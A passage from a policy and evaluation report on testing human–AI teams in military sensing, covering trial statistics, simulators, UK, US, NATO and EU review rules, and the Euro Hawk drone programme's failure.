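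In a trial of this size, the pair's extra false alarms are well established, but its lower detection rate is only probable. The pair and the AI gave different answers on 14 hostile boats, and the AI was right on 11 of them. If the two were equally good, a split at least that uneven would happen about six times in 100. They also differed on 36 harmless boats, and the AI was right on 27 of them. Chance would produce a split at least that uneven only about four times in 1,000.

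Both calculations treat the boats as independent, which is too generous if two of the 20 operators did most of the wrong overruling. The reviewer should therefore ask for each operator's results. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025), a three-arm study of people marking brief awakenings in sleep recordings, found that the AI and the average human-AI team both outperformed the average person working alone, but that the benefit varied considerably from person to person.

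Comparing results for the same boats across the arms can also reveal over-reliance, which Hunter and colleagues define as following AI advice on a problem that the user would have solved better alone. Suppose unaided operators had found six of the 10 hostile boats that the AI missed, while operators with the AI found only three. The AI probably led its users to miss three boats that they would have found alone, though a programme would need many more such boats to be sure.

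The pattern in the invented table is common in practice. *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams* reports five experiments in which people decided whether two photographs showed the same face. The researchers based the algorithm that aided them on a real network and added errors of their own. When this aid was more than 90.5 per cent accurate, people did better with it than they had alone, but never as well as the aid by itself. They overturned some of its correct decisions and let some of its wrong ones through.

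### A periscope trial

*Meaningful Communication but not Superficial Anthropomorphism Facilitates Human-Automation Trust Calibration* (Carter, Loft and Visser, 2023) tested a sensing aid similar to the Brazilian prototype. In a simulator, 98 students looked through a periscope at 96 images of ships and judged each ship's class (warship or merchant) and heading (one of eight). The aid, called SAM, suggested an answer, which the students could accept or replace with their own.

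SAM was right about half the ships. It was always right in clear weather, right half the time in haze and always wrong in fog. It was right about 67 per cent of near ships and 33 per cent of far ones. With 16 images for each combination of weather and range, those figures can only mean that SAM was right about every ship in clear weather and every near ship in haze, and wrong about all the others. Someone who worked this out could have predicted every error from the weather and range.

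Some students saw a humanoid robot's face and others saw a camera lens. SAM's voice stayed flat, rose and fell at random, or rose on whichever part of its answer was wrong. The face made no detectable difference to how well students judged when to accept SAM's advice, but the voice that rose on errors clearly helped them.

The trial tests communication well, but it is weaker evidence that the aid is useful. No group worked without SAM, so the trial can't show whether students would have classified ships better by themselves, especially in fog. The informative voice was also right about every mistake SAM made, which no real classifier can match. A navy repeating the trial should add a group without SAM, use submarine officers, and include some errors in what the voice says.

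### What a clean record proves

Suppose operators handle 300 contacts with the system and make no serious mistake. If the true failure rate were 1 per cent, the chance of a clean run would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. A rate of 1 per cent is therefore still just compatible with the result at 95 per cent confidence. In general, the highest compatible rate p after n clean trials is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n),

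which is close to 3 ÷ n. For a system that handles 10,000 contacts, 1 per cent means 100 failures. To show that the rate is below 0.1 per cent, testers need about 3,000 clean trials. A single failure in the original 300 would raise the limit from 1 per cent to about 1.6.

The formula assumes that the trials are independent, and 300 frames of one boat provide little more evidence than one trial. Each operator's results are also related, because an operator who misunderstands a label will misunderstand it repeatedly. If 10 operators handle 30 contacts each and each operator's results are only mildly correlated (a coefficient of 0.1), the 300 trials provide about as much evidence as 77 independent ones, and the limit rises to about 4 per cent.

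The trials must also resemble the conditions of use. Three hundred trials without a failure in good weather do not establish the failure rate in fog. No number of trials can establish the failure rate against an enemy who chooses the conditions, because the enemy will look for an approach that defeats the system.

### Simulators and digital twins

A simulator can show every operator the same fog, the same undetected boat and the same camera failure, which no sea trial can do. It can also include attacks that would be too dangerous to stage. This makes it the best place to test whether people understand a display. It is less suited to studying fear or boredom, because operators know that nobody will die and that someone is watching them.

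A digital twin is a computer model of a particular piece of equipment or place, which engineers update with measurements from the real one. A twin of the coastal camera could produce thousands of views of a boat in different light. According to the programme for ITEA's *AI in Test & Evaluation Forum*, an industry event, such twins and reconstructed test ranges will speed up evaluation and save a lot of money. They may well do so for conditions the engineers have modelled correctly.

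Test evidence is circular if engineers use one formula to draw mist in both the training and test images, because a high score then shows that the classifier has learned the formula. The same Department of Defense guidebook warns that a system trained on unrepresentative data may appear effective when the test data are also unrealistic.

Testers can check a twin by comparing its predictions with the results of real patrols that were not used to build it. If it predicts detection rates of 90 per cent in clear weather and 60 per cent in mist, and the patrols give 88 and 35, they can use it for clear weather but still need live trials at sea for mist. A twin that passes this check can reduce the number of live trials, but it cannot reveal a problem that nobody thought to model, such as gulls nesting in front of the lens.

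### Changed sensors, weather and deception

The guidebook notes that changes such as a dirty camera lens or a new lightweight hardware component can make an AI component less effective. Testing every combination of conditions is impossible. Six types of boat, five kinds of weather, four states of the camera, three ranges, and day or night make 720 combinations, and testing each 300 times would take 216,000 trials. The guidebook therefore suggests giving priority to unusual cases and to conditions that the training data barely cover.

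Tests of deception need people whose job is to beat the system. They might cover a launcher with fishing nets, broadcast a ferry's identity or paint a pattern that confuses the classifier. The useful results are how long they take to find a trick that works, whether the operators notice it, and whether the operators can still do their job after they stop trusting the camera. Comparing the three arms helps here too, because a trick that fools the classifier may not fool a person, and vice versa.

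After deployment, performance may fall even if nobody changes the software, for instance because fishermen buy a new kind of boat. The guidebook recommends monitoring the system in the field and testing it again after retraining. It also suggests that testers consider evaluating the operators again, since people often become less engaged as AI takes over their tasks. To notice a falling detection rate, the navy has to keep sending out its own boats, as it did in the field trial.

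A new version of the AI can be retested without repeating the whole trial. Engineers can run it on all the old recordings overnight and pick out the boats for which its answers have changed. Operators then need to see a sample of those boats, mixed with others so that they don't know which are which. The earlier results for operators working without the AI remain useful as long as the crews, the sensors and the boats on that coast stay much the same.

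### Official test guidance

In 2020, Fraunhofer VVS wrote that there were no test procedures specific to AI. The US Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024) has since set out procedures for AI-enabled and autonomous systems. Operational testing examines a system under realistic mission conditions. Developmental testing starts earlier and runs alongside the engineering, so that the team can find and fix faults. The US guidebook of February 2025 covers developmental testing of AI, and the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) followed in September.

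The February guidebook also summarises a framework from the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO) for testing how people work with AI. CDAO links to the framework from its testing page. The framework covers 13 topics and recommends a test action for each. Its recommendations include checking how well operators can predict the system and whether they know its limits, measuring awareness by more than self-report, and measuring workload in both normal and abnormal conditions. CDAO says no ready-made measurements exist for two topics, explanations and unexpected behaviour that emerges from interactions.

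This is good advice on what to measure, but each programme still has to set its own pass marks and find people who can run the tests. A guidebook can do little to train those people. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023) found shortcomings in the US Air Force's training of AI testers, as well as in its simulation and human-systems integration.

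### Quick experiments and formal trials

The US Air Force uses quick field experiments, called DASH, to test AI for battle management. The team behind them ran three in 2025. In *Air Force AI Shortens Targeting & Attack* (Osborn, 2026), the team's director, Colonel John Ohlund, says they were designed to find out whether AI was ready, whether industry had usable tools, and how good the AI was. He also says that all the hypotheses turned out to be true. That is encouraging for the Air Force, but it suggests that the experiments were better at demonstrating promise than at finding faults.

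Quick tests have advantages. They can reveal a confusing label in an afternoon with six operators, before anyone plans a formal trial, and they suit software that changes often. War on the Rocks' *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* says that testing once and deploying forever is obsolete for generative models, which change constantly, and favours rapid cycles in near-operational settings. It also warns that limiting evaluation to the 30 days the Pentagon now allows for adopting new frontier models would defeat its purpose, because operators learn not to trust a model when nobody has worked out where it fails.

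Formal trials are slower than quick experiments because testers have to fix the pass marks beforehand, recruit ordinary crews and collect enough rare cases to support a conclusion. CNAS's *Safe and Effective* (2025) argues that rigorous methods matter more than ever as armed forces field these systems. The Pentagon's strategy of January 2026 puts speed first but, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, also directs the department to measure how new AI affects the mission. A programme needs a comparison arm to measure that effect.

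A quick experiment with 40 contacts and no failures does not rule out a failure rate of about 7 per cent. That is enough evidence to choose between two display layouts, since the team can change the layout back next week, but far too little to justify halving the number of operators on watch or letting the system report contacts without a person's approval.

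## Which official rules require such reviews, and what do they cover?

The rules that apply to a navy determine whether it may halve its watch on such thin evidence. In Britain, a team planning the coastal camera must assess its ethical risks at the outset. An American team would have principles to follow, but the one directive that requires a high-level review of human control covers only weapon systems, so it would not apply to a camera by itself. European funding rules, NATO principles and the law on new weapons apply to some of the remaining projects.

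### Britain's directive for defence AI

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022) made five principles British policy: human-centricity, responsibility, understanding, bias and harm mitigation, and reliability. It also called for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. That involvement can be live supervision or limits set in advance, so the policy would allow the frigate's automatic missile defences.

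In November 2024, the UK Ministry of Defence turned the principles into instructions in *JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024). The directive is internal policy, not an Act of Parliament, but all the ministry's staff have to apply it, from before the concept stage until disposal. It covers scientific research at every technology readiness level, and its first example of software within scope is object detection, recognition and identification for intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance. A British version of the Brazilian periscope would therefore have come under the directive while it was still an idea.

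"Human-centricity" here differs from Koch's anthropocentric design. A team has to identify everyone the AI may affect, including civilians and the targets of military action, and judge whether the benefits outweigh the harms. The passengers on a refugee boat would count, whereas the Australian risk matrix covered only risk to the project.

Responsibility and understanding cover most of what the operator needs. For every agreed use, the project must state where people exercise control and who is accountable, and must review both if the use changes. It must also work out how much each group of people needs to understand. The ministry accepts that an individual output of a neural network may be impossible to explain, and relies on testing to establish how far to trust the system as a whole.

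Under JSP 936, if software advises an operator, the team "should" identify other sources of information and where they came from. An officer would need this to notice that an ally's report was based on data from the ship's own camera. Many of JSP 936's other requirements use "must", so a project short of time could drop this one more easily.

The directive also requires performance targets, with stronger evidence for them where the risk of failure is greater. When AI replaces or assists lookouts, the team has to consider the targets that already apply to lookouts. It may then try to show that the new arrangement is "globally at least equivalent", meaning at least as good overall. In sensing, this test can miss a decline in performance on one type of object. The retrained classifier in the earlier example did better overall but worse on attack boats, so it would pass unless the team set a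 separate target for each type of boat.

### Who can stop a British project?

Each of the ministry's main budget-holding organisations must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer, who ensures that its AI projects have suitable ethical assurance. Each year, the organisation's board sends a statement backed by auditable evidence to one of the ministry's two most senior civil servants. Project teams assess ethical risk at the start and after any material change. The resulting rating determines who must approve the work, and the riskiest projects go to a senior committee or to ministers.

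The rating uses residual risk, the risk that remains if all the safeguards work as intended. That assumption is reasonable for a lock or a fuse, whose reliability engineers can measure, but less safe when the safeguard is a person.

Suppose the camera would mislabel 20 attack boats a year as fishing boats. If the team assumes that operators catch 90 per cent of the mistakes, two get through, and the project may need only local approval. Participants in Patton and colleagues' radar task accepted wrong labels 71 per cent of the time, and if operators did the same, 14 of the 20 would get through. Those participants were volunteers, not a naval crew, so the figure for real operators could be much lower. Even so, the rating should be based on a measured figure rather than on a procedure that requires operators to check.

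JSP 936 requires an organisation to halt development or deployment safely if the risks are unacceptable, until it can manage them. Its examples are imminent and significant harm, severe harm that is already happening, and catastrophic risk. These fit a fielded system much better than a laboratory project. A team training a classifier on pictures of the wrong coast is not yet harming anyone, so the requirement will rarely apply during early research, when changing course is easiest.

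In the earlier policy statement, the UK Ministry of Defence promises to explore ambitious options instead of filtering out ideas at the design stage. This need not conflict with an early assessment, since assessors can send an idea back for changes. But the promise also suggests that few officials will expect the assessment to end a project.

Independence is also limited. Large or risky projects "should" have an ethics manager and an independent means of ethics assurance, but the ethics manager can hold another job in the organisation if they are demonstrably competent and independent. A project that cannot meet a requirement may depart from it after assessing and managing the extra risk. JSP 536, a separate set of rules, governs research on human participants. It would protect officers who take part in a simulator trial, but that is separate from judging whether the camera helps them.

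### American principles and the toolkit

In February 2020, the US Department of Defense adopted five ethical principles for AI, which require it to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. Being governable means, among other things, that a system can be switched off if it behaves in unintended ways. A memorandum in May 2021 added six tenets for putting the principles into practice, and a 2022 plan divided the tenets into 64 pieces of work. In November 2023, the Chief Digital and AI Office released the Responsible AI Toolkit, which gives project teams questions and tools for following the principles throughout a system's life.

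The US policy works differently from the British directive. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that Alissa Czyz, who led a review of the policy for the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), told NPR that the tenets are "a memo" and not a department instruction. The reviewers surveyed ten officials about ten projects. Four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system after deployment. According to GAO, the department reported 378 uses of AI in February 2026, so ten projects cannot show how common these gaps are, but they do show that a project can go ahead with them.

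The work meant to make the principles more concrete is also unfinished. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) reports that, as of April 2026, 29 of the 64 efforts were incomplete and the division responsible had filled three of its ten posts.

A sensing programme in the United States still has binding duties. The engineering instruction discussed earlier directs the lead systems engineer to use human-centred design, and the department also has guidance on testing people together with AI. But the lead systems engineer belongs to the programme, and nobody outside it has to agree that the operator will have enough time, information and authority.

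### Directive 3000.09

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, is the rule that requires a senior review. It applies to the whole department, and its central requirement is that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The interface must be readily understandable to trained operators, show the system's status and provide clear procedures for switching functions on and off.

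Under the directive, a weapon system counts as autonomous if it can choose targets and attack them by itself after someone has switched it on. Unless an exemption applies, senior officials must approve such a system before formal development and again before fielding.

The exemptions from the senior review are broad. They cover weapons that attack only targets an operator has selected, and systems that defend a ship or base against sudden or massed attacks under an operator's supervision, which describes the frigate's missile defences. The Deputy Secretary can also waive the review for urgent military need. According to Breaking Defense, the department had not required any weapon to go through the review as of 2019, so the directive has probably mainly influenced what developers chose not to propose, or how they designed systems to stay within the exemptions.

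For sensing, the directive's scope matters more than its exemptions. The directive does not apply to unarmed platforms or to systems that are not weapon systems. If the coastal camera misidentified a ferry as an attack boat and a commander ordered a strike by radio in response, the directive would still not apply to the camera.

*Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that this boundary is out of date. Software can now combine sensor feeds, assign targets and decide when to strike, and the paper argues that such software should count as a weapon system even though it carries no explosive. The argument is convincing for software that selects and engages targets. The camera's status is less clear. The paper's proposed definition still requires selecting and engaging targets without further human intervention, which would exclude the camera, but the paper also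 places any agent whose actions can lead to a kill within scope, which could include it.

In *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) would rather update the definitions than rewrite them completely. The Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that there is no agreed international definition to adopt instead.

### What changed in Washington in 2025 and 2026

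In August 2025 the department moved the Chief Digital and AI Office, which had reported to the Deputy Secretary, under the official in charge of research and engineering. The people who oversee responsible AI now work for an official whose main task is to produce new technology.

In January 2026 a new AI strategy kept the phrase "Responsible AI" but changed its emphasis. According to GAO, it now means, among other things, using models free of usage policies that might limit lawful military applications. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth also ordered that suppliers accept "any lawful use" of their models. When the AI company Anthropic refused to drop its safeguards against fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, the Pentagon took what *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) calls unprecedented coercive actions against it. A supplier's usage policy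 is a poor substitute for a public rule because the supplier can change it at will, but it was still a limit set from outside the department.

The Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April but did not publish it. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, says the doctrine describes future systems in which AI starts actions and people monitor them, whereas a person now starts each action. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions. If such systems come into use, trials in which an operator approves each contact will no longer test the job operators do.

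On 5 June President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It replaced the previous administration's memorandum on AI in national security and ordered an update of Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by 3 September, followed by yearly reviews. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline, so a programme should check for a newer text before relying on the 2023 version.

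The memorandum requires AI to be "controllable", which it defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action as needed. This definition covers part of what NATO's research group meant by human control, but it doesn't require that the operator have enough time to act, so an alarm that gave the operator two seconds to correct a mistake might satisfy it.

Another provision is meant to stop suppliers from cutting off the armed forces, but it could also help with retraining. It bars companies from materially modifying an AI system on which the armed forces depend unless the government knows and approves. A navy could use such a clause to prevent a contractor from replacing the camera's classifier without approval.

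Congress may put more of this into law. In June, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would make the directive's review process statutory. A system would have to allow supervision and termination by its operators, give them adequate monitoring data, and record how it selected targets. The bill would also create a repository of failures and near misses, and have the Pentagon study whether AI erodes essential skills. That study could show whether lookouts are losing the habit of searching for themselves. Liang explains that the House version is less specific and leaves more to the Pentagon. Negotiators were still working on a final text when Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform* appeared, so none of these provisions should be treated as binding yet.

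A memorandum on defences against drones, which Hegseth signed on 28 September, has already shortened reviews. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a corrected version had been issued by 10 November. Lawyers should finish reviewing a counter-drone weapon within 10 days of receiving the information they need. Equipment that is not a weapon, "such as passive sensors", will not undergo extensive review, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*.

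A camera is a passive sensor, the part of the system that receives the lightest review. Yet if its software labels a friendly drone hostile, a crew with a few seconds to act may shoot the drone down.

Some of the memorandum's rules are sensible. A purchase counts as a success only if operators have the training, staff and permissions to use the equipment lawfully and safely. Approvals can be temporary or conditional, like the daylight-only approval of the coastal camera. The memorandum also bars the services from repeating a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. This saves time but depends on someone recognising that retraining can be a material change. Reviewers with doubts will find it easier to approve a request, because an official who refuses one has to sign an explanation and send it to a central task force, and commanders are to weigh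 the risk of delay alongside the risk of use.

### Legal weapons reviews

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts "a new weapon, means or method of warfare" to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Many states, including Britain and Germany, are parties to the protocol. The United States is not a party, but its own policy requires legal reviews of weapons.

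The word "study" means that the duty begins very early. In practice, reviews often come late in a purchase, as Roberson and colleagues noted in their account of Athena AI. The state reviews its own weapons, generally with its own lawyers, and does not have to publish the result. If the lawyers find that the law would always prohibit the weapon, the state cannot lawfully use it. If the law would prohibit it only in some circumstances, they can recommend limits, such as not using a weapon with a particular classifier in fog.

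Such a review considers human-centred design only where it affects whether attacks are lawful. A lawyer has to know whether a weapon's operators can distinguish a warship from a ferry, so evidence about their errors is relevant. A display that exhausts operators would matter only if it made unlawful attacks likely.

Lawyers disagree about whether a sensing or decision aid needs a review. On a narrow reading, a weapon is something that causes harm, and a camera only informs the people who decide. Those people remain bound by the law whatever the screen shows. This reading is also practical, because reviewing every radar and map would leave a state little time to review missiles.

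Those who favour a broader reading argue that "means or method of warfare" must cover more than "weapon". If a navy attacks boats because software has identified them as hostile, the software is part of how it fights. A review of the missile alone would establish that it goes where the navy sends it, but would not cover the identification that led the navy to fire.

The broader reading seems better when commanders will use the output to choose targets and cannot easily check it in the time available. That reading need not cover a camera that helps a harbour master count ferries. Because the same software can serve either purpose, a review should start from the decision the software supports. The table applies the rules to three uses of the coastal camera.

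| Use of the camera | JSP 936 | Directive 3000.09 (2023 text) | Legal weapons review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts a lookout, who reports the boat to a commander | Applies | Does not apply | Disputed |
| Marks possible targets within a gun system, and an operator selects one | Applies | Applies, normally without the senior review | Applies to the gun system, and should include the software |
| Selects a boat and fires the gun without further approval | Applies | Applies, with the senior review unless an exemption covers it | Applies |

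The network, its training data and its mistakes could be identical in the first two cases. A programme can therefore take a classifier outside the scope of the US directive by supplying it as a separate information system, even if the gun crew relies on it just as much.

### NATO, the European Defence Fund and Germany

NATO's members agreed six principles for the responsible use of AI in October 2021: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. The principles cover sensing as well as weapons, but they are political commitments that each ally carries out for itself. A year later the alliance set up a Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board, which in February 2023 started on a certification standard due by the end of that year. According to the UK Ministry of Defence, the board was still developing the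 standard in November 2024. The board cannot stop a national programme, but a finished standard could still matter a good deal if allies wrote it into contracts.

The European Defence Fund, through which the EU pays for joint defence research and development, has more direct power over the projects it supports. Under Article 7 of its 2021 regulation, applicants assess the ethics of their own proposal, and the European Commission then screens it with help from independent experts. Proposals that raise serious issues get a fuller assessment. The Commission must reject any ethically unacceptable proposal, and it can write conditions into the funding agreement. The regulation also bars funding for lethal autonomous weapons that do not allow meaningful human control over selecting and engaging human targets.

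This screening covers early research, and it applies to fusion algorithms as well as missiles. Its weakness is that the experts judge a proposal before the work begins, when there is no display or classifier to test. They can ask whether the consortium has planned sessions with operators, but not what those sessions found. A company that funds its research another way does not need the Commission's approval.

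Germany's clearest formal duty is the legal weapons review, which an internal defence ministry regulation has covered since 2016. The ethics working group for the Future Combat Air System looked at much more, including displays and operators' understanding, but its influence depended on persuading Airbus and its partners. Koch wants analyses of controllability and accountability that would go further than either, because they would accompany a project from the start, whether or not it counted as a weapon.

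### The military exclusion in the EU AI Act

Article 2 of the EU's AI Act excludes systems marketed, put into service or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whatever type of organisation is involved, so the Act does not require reviews of them. Defence remains largely a national responsibility in the EU, and lawmakers reasoned that international law was better suited to regulating military operations.

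Article 14 requires designers of a high-risk system to enable the people overseeing it to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, override its output and stop it. Once the rules for high-risk systems apply, a border agency that uses a camera to detect people in boats may have to meet these requirements, while a navy that uses the same camera to decide whether to open fire will not.

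The exclusion depends on use, so a system can lose it. If the navy lends its camera to the border police, the Act can apply to that use even though the software has not changed. A supplier hoping to sell to both therefore has a commercial reason to meet the civilian standard from the start, and a navy can ask for the resulting evidence. The navy would still need its own tests, because the civilian evidence will include little on jamming or deception.

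### The Global Commission and the meetings of 2026

The Global Commission on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, an expert group initiated by the Dutch government, published its report *Responsible by Design* in September 2025. The Commission wants responsibility built into military AI from the beginning, which is close to Koch's position. The report is not binding, but governments and programme managers can borrow from it, as they can from the Australian tools.

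States have been reluctant to agree on much more. At the February 2026 summit on responsible military AI in A Coruña, Spain, 35 of the 85 countries present signed a declaration of principles, but the United States and China did not. A separate group of government experts meets in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons to discuss lethal autonomous weapons. Any new treaty text would bind only the states that accepted it, and given the group's subject, it is unlikely to settle a navy's obligations to its camera operators.

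### Comparing the regimes

| Regime | Does it bind? | When does it apply? | Who reviews? | Can they stop the work? | Human-centred matters | Unarmed sensing tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JSP 936 (UK) | Yes, ministry staff | Before the concept stage to disposal | The organisation itself; senior committees or ministers for high risks | Yes, if the risk is unacceptable | Effects on people, control, understanding, accountability | Covered |
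| US principles, tenets and toolkit | Weakly, as policy memoranda and guidance | Whole life | Mainly the service or agency running the project | Not by themselves | Responsibility, traceability, ability to switch off | Covered |
| Directive 3000.09 (US, 2023 text) | Yes, the whole department | Senior review before formal development and before fielding | Senior officials | Yes, unless exempt or waived | Human judgement over force, understandable interface | Outside |
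| Legal weapons review | Yes, parties to the protocol | Study to adoption | The state's own reviewers | Yes, if use would be unlawful | Those that affect lawful use | Disputed |
| NATO principles | Political commitment | Whole life | Each ally | No | Accountability, explainability, governability | Covered |
| European Defence Fund screening | Yes, for applicants | Before the grant | The Commission, with independent experts | It can refuse funds | Ethics in general; human control of lethal autonomous weapons | Covered |
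| EU AI Act | Not for exclusively military use | – | – | – | Human oversight and automation bias, in civilian high-risk systems | Only if they also have a civilian use |
| Global Commission and summits | No | – | Nobody | No | Responsibility from the design stage | Recommendations only |

Few of these regimes give anyone real power over early research. The US senior review begins just before formal development, by which time researchers may already have chosen the training images and the types of boat the classifier can identify. JSP 936 and the European screening start earlier, but JSP 936's criteria for halting work suit later stages, and the European screening assesses a plan. Article 36 should apply during study, but only to something the state already regards as a weapon, means or method of warfare.

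Sensing tools outside a weapon system have the weakest safeguards where errors may have the most serious consequences. British rules cover these tools fully. American teams have principles to follow, and the counter-drone memorandum further lightens the review of passive sensors. The Patriot software that classified a British Tornado as a missile was part of a weapon, so the weapon's reviewers were clearly responsible for checking for classification errors. If a separate network had supplied the same wrong label, the launcher's reviewers could have found nothing wrong with the launcher, and nobody else might have had a duty to check the network.

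The regimes also leave each programme to set its own pass marks. None specifies how many of the classifier's mistakes an operator must catch, how many seconds a decision needs, or how many alerts an hour are too many. Central rules could hardly set one figure for a submarine, a fighter and a headquarters, but they could require each programme to set its own figures before the trial and show them to someone outside the programme. At present, an official can fully comply with most of these rules without seeing any results from an operator.

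## Why do reviews fail to change a programme, and what would make them count?

Officials can also see the evidence and still leave a programme unchanged. Germany spent more than €500 million on a surveillance drone called Euro Hawk and never put it into service. The country's most senior soldier had described the decisive problem more than five years before the defence ministry signed the contract.

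### Euro Hawk

Euro Hawk was a German version of the Global Hawk, a large American drone that flies at high altitude. Northrop Grumman built the aircraft, and the European company EADS supplied ISIS, a set of sensors for intercepting radio and radar signals. The ministry planned to buy a demonstrator and four production aircraft to replace crewed planes that stopped flying in 2010.

The production aircraft needed type certification, in which an aviation authority checks that a design is safe to fly. Werkhäuser (2013) reports in *Euro Hawk drone debacle* that flight clearance in European airspace was the key factor in the cancellation.

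The Bundestag's *Plenarprotokoll 17/252* (2013) records the debate that closed a nine-week parliamentary inquiry and shows how early the warnings came. The speakers were three weeks from an election and blamed each other's ministers, but they disputed few of the dates. AIN's *Germany Cancels Further Euro Hawk Procurement* (2013) gives the date and value of the contract, and the German weekly Jungle World reports what officials admitted knowing by the end of 2011.

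| When | Event | What a review could still have changed |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | General Harald Kujat, head of the armed forces, warns that flying drones in controlled airspace will first require extensive work on certification | The choice of aircraft |
| January 2007 | The ministry signs a $559 million contract | Whether payments depended on progress with certification |
| 2010 | Specialists postpone certification of the production aircraft and concentrate on the prototype | Whether to finish the prototype on those terms |
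| End of 2011 | Officials know that normal certification would take considerable extra effort | The production aircraft, but little of the development cost |
| May 2013 | Defence Minister Thomas de Maizière cancels the production aircraft | How to use the sensors |

When de Maizière took office in March 2011, the ministry had spent or committed 85 per cent of the available money, according to Thomas Silberhorn, an MP from the minister's party group. The share had reached 93 per cent by the time the ministry's leaders learned of the difficulties. The opposition MP Rainer Arnold put the loss at about €600 million. If that was also the total available, about €90 million was uncommitted at the first date and €42 million at the second. Omid Nouripour, another opposition MP, objected that committed money was not yet spent, so an earlier stop might have recovered more.

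The late decision still had value. Silberhorn put the price of the four production aircraft at €515 million and the extra cost of certification at up to €600 million, with no guarantee that the authority would approve them.

Angelika Bauch, an auditor, told the inquiry that project controls had not worked and that the ministry should have reassessed the programme in 2011, according to Shephard Media's *Inquiry investigates Euro Hawk failures*. DefenceTalk's *German Auditor Criticizes Euro Hawk Drone Project Failings* (2013) reports that she said the ministry should have considered cancelling the programme as early as 2009, which was already two years after the contract.

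A review before 2007 could have asked the aviation authority what documents it needed, asked the Americans whether they would release them, and compared the cost with that of a crewed aircraft. This is partly hindsight, and a crewed aircraft would have had its own problems. But Kujat had raised both certification and the release of American technology in 2001. The project leader later told the inquiry that such questions "ran in the background", and the head of a military test centre said they had been given low priority.

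Government MPs defended the decision to finish the prototype after the problem was clear. Markus Grübel compared it to a mountain tour, where the best way down is sometimes over the summit. The comparison is fair if finishing bought something worth more than the roughly €90 million still to be spent. The money already spent was no reason to continue, because nobody could recover it either way.

The answer depended on ISIS, which the ministry hoped to install in another aircraft. Government MPs said the sensors worked, while Arnold said operational tests had never taken place. No speaker cited a result from the analysts who would have had to interpret the signals. A reviewer in 2011 would have needed such a result to decide whether the sensors were worth finishing.

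Germany first turned to the Triton, another relative of the Global Hawk, then switched in 2020 to a crewed aircraft, a converted business jet (Janes). The first of three jets is due in 2027 (Rozouvan, *Lufthansa Technik Defense to complete PEGASUS SIGINT integration by end of 2026*). By then the armed forces will have waited about 17 years for a replacement. This time one company, Lufthansa Technik Defense, manages both civil and military certification (AVweb, *Germany’s Next-Gen Surveillance Plane Touches Down*).

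Euro Hawk failed over airworthiness, so it is only indirect evidence about displays and operators. The two issues are alike in that early choices largely determine both, and a programme can put off testing either until it has spent most of its money. Koch did not name the failed German drone programme he mentioned to Dickmann, so it may not have been Euro Hawk.

### Rules and powers that nobody used

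Joachim Spatz, an MP from the governing coalition, pointed out that the ministry's procurement rules from 2000 called for officials to consider legal questions and cooperation with partners, as well as technology, when they examined a prototype. Arnold said that the ministry could have ended the development contract at any time.

Neither helped, because work continued unless someone intervened, and nobody was required to intervene. De Maizière maintained that his staff had always described the problems as solvable. Arnold replied that a minister is most useful while a problem can still be solved. Reviewers who are told a problem is "solvable" should therefore ask who will solve it, by what date and at what cost, and what will happen to the programme if it isn't solved by then.

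A checklist for a coastal camera can fail in the same way. Suppose one item is whether operators can recognise doubtful labels, and the team writes "to be tested before fielding". If the next payment arrives anyway, the team has little reason to run the test while the display is still practical to change.

### Reviewers who need the programme

People inside a programme know it best but have reasons to want it to continue. According to Jan van Aken, an MP who had opposed the Euro Hawk drone from the start, the ministry asked a company to examine its own product during the search for a successor. Bundestag (2013), a set of questions from opposition MPs, also concerns lobbying by EADS and the company's part in the study of alternatives. These accusations come from opponents, but the problem is real, because a ministry has to ask the manufacturer what an aircraft can do and then needs someone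 else to check the answer.

People's careers can also depend on a project. Spatz wanted a culture in which staff could pass bad news upwards. An engineer who reports that operators miss one boat in three may delay a project on which colleagues' jobs depend. The report is more likely to reach the top if the engineer's employer does not lose funding when the project ends.

### Secrecy and missing data

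Jungle World reports that auditors examining Euro Hawk at first received documents with decisive passages blacked out. Hoff and Koppelin (2013), two MPs from the governing coalition, say that the auditors got full access after members of the budget committee had pressed for it from February 2013. The ministry cancelled the production aircraft in May. The auditors' access probably added to the pressure to cancel, though officials already knew about the certification problem.

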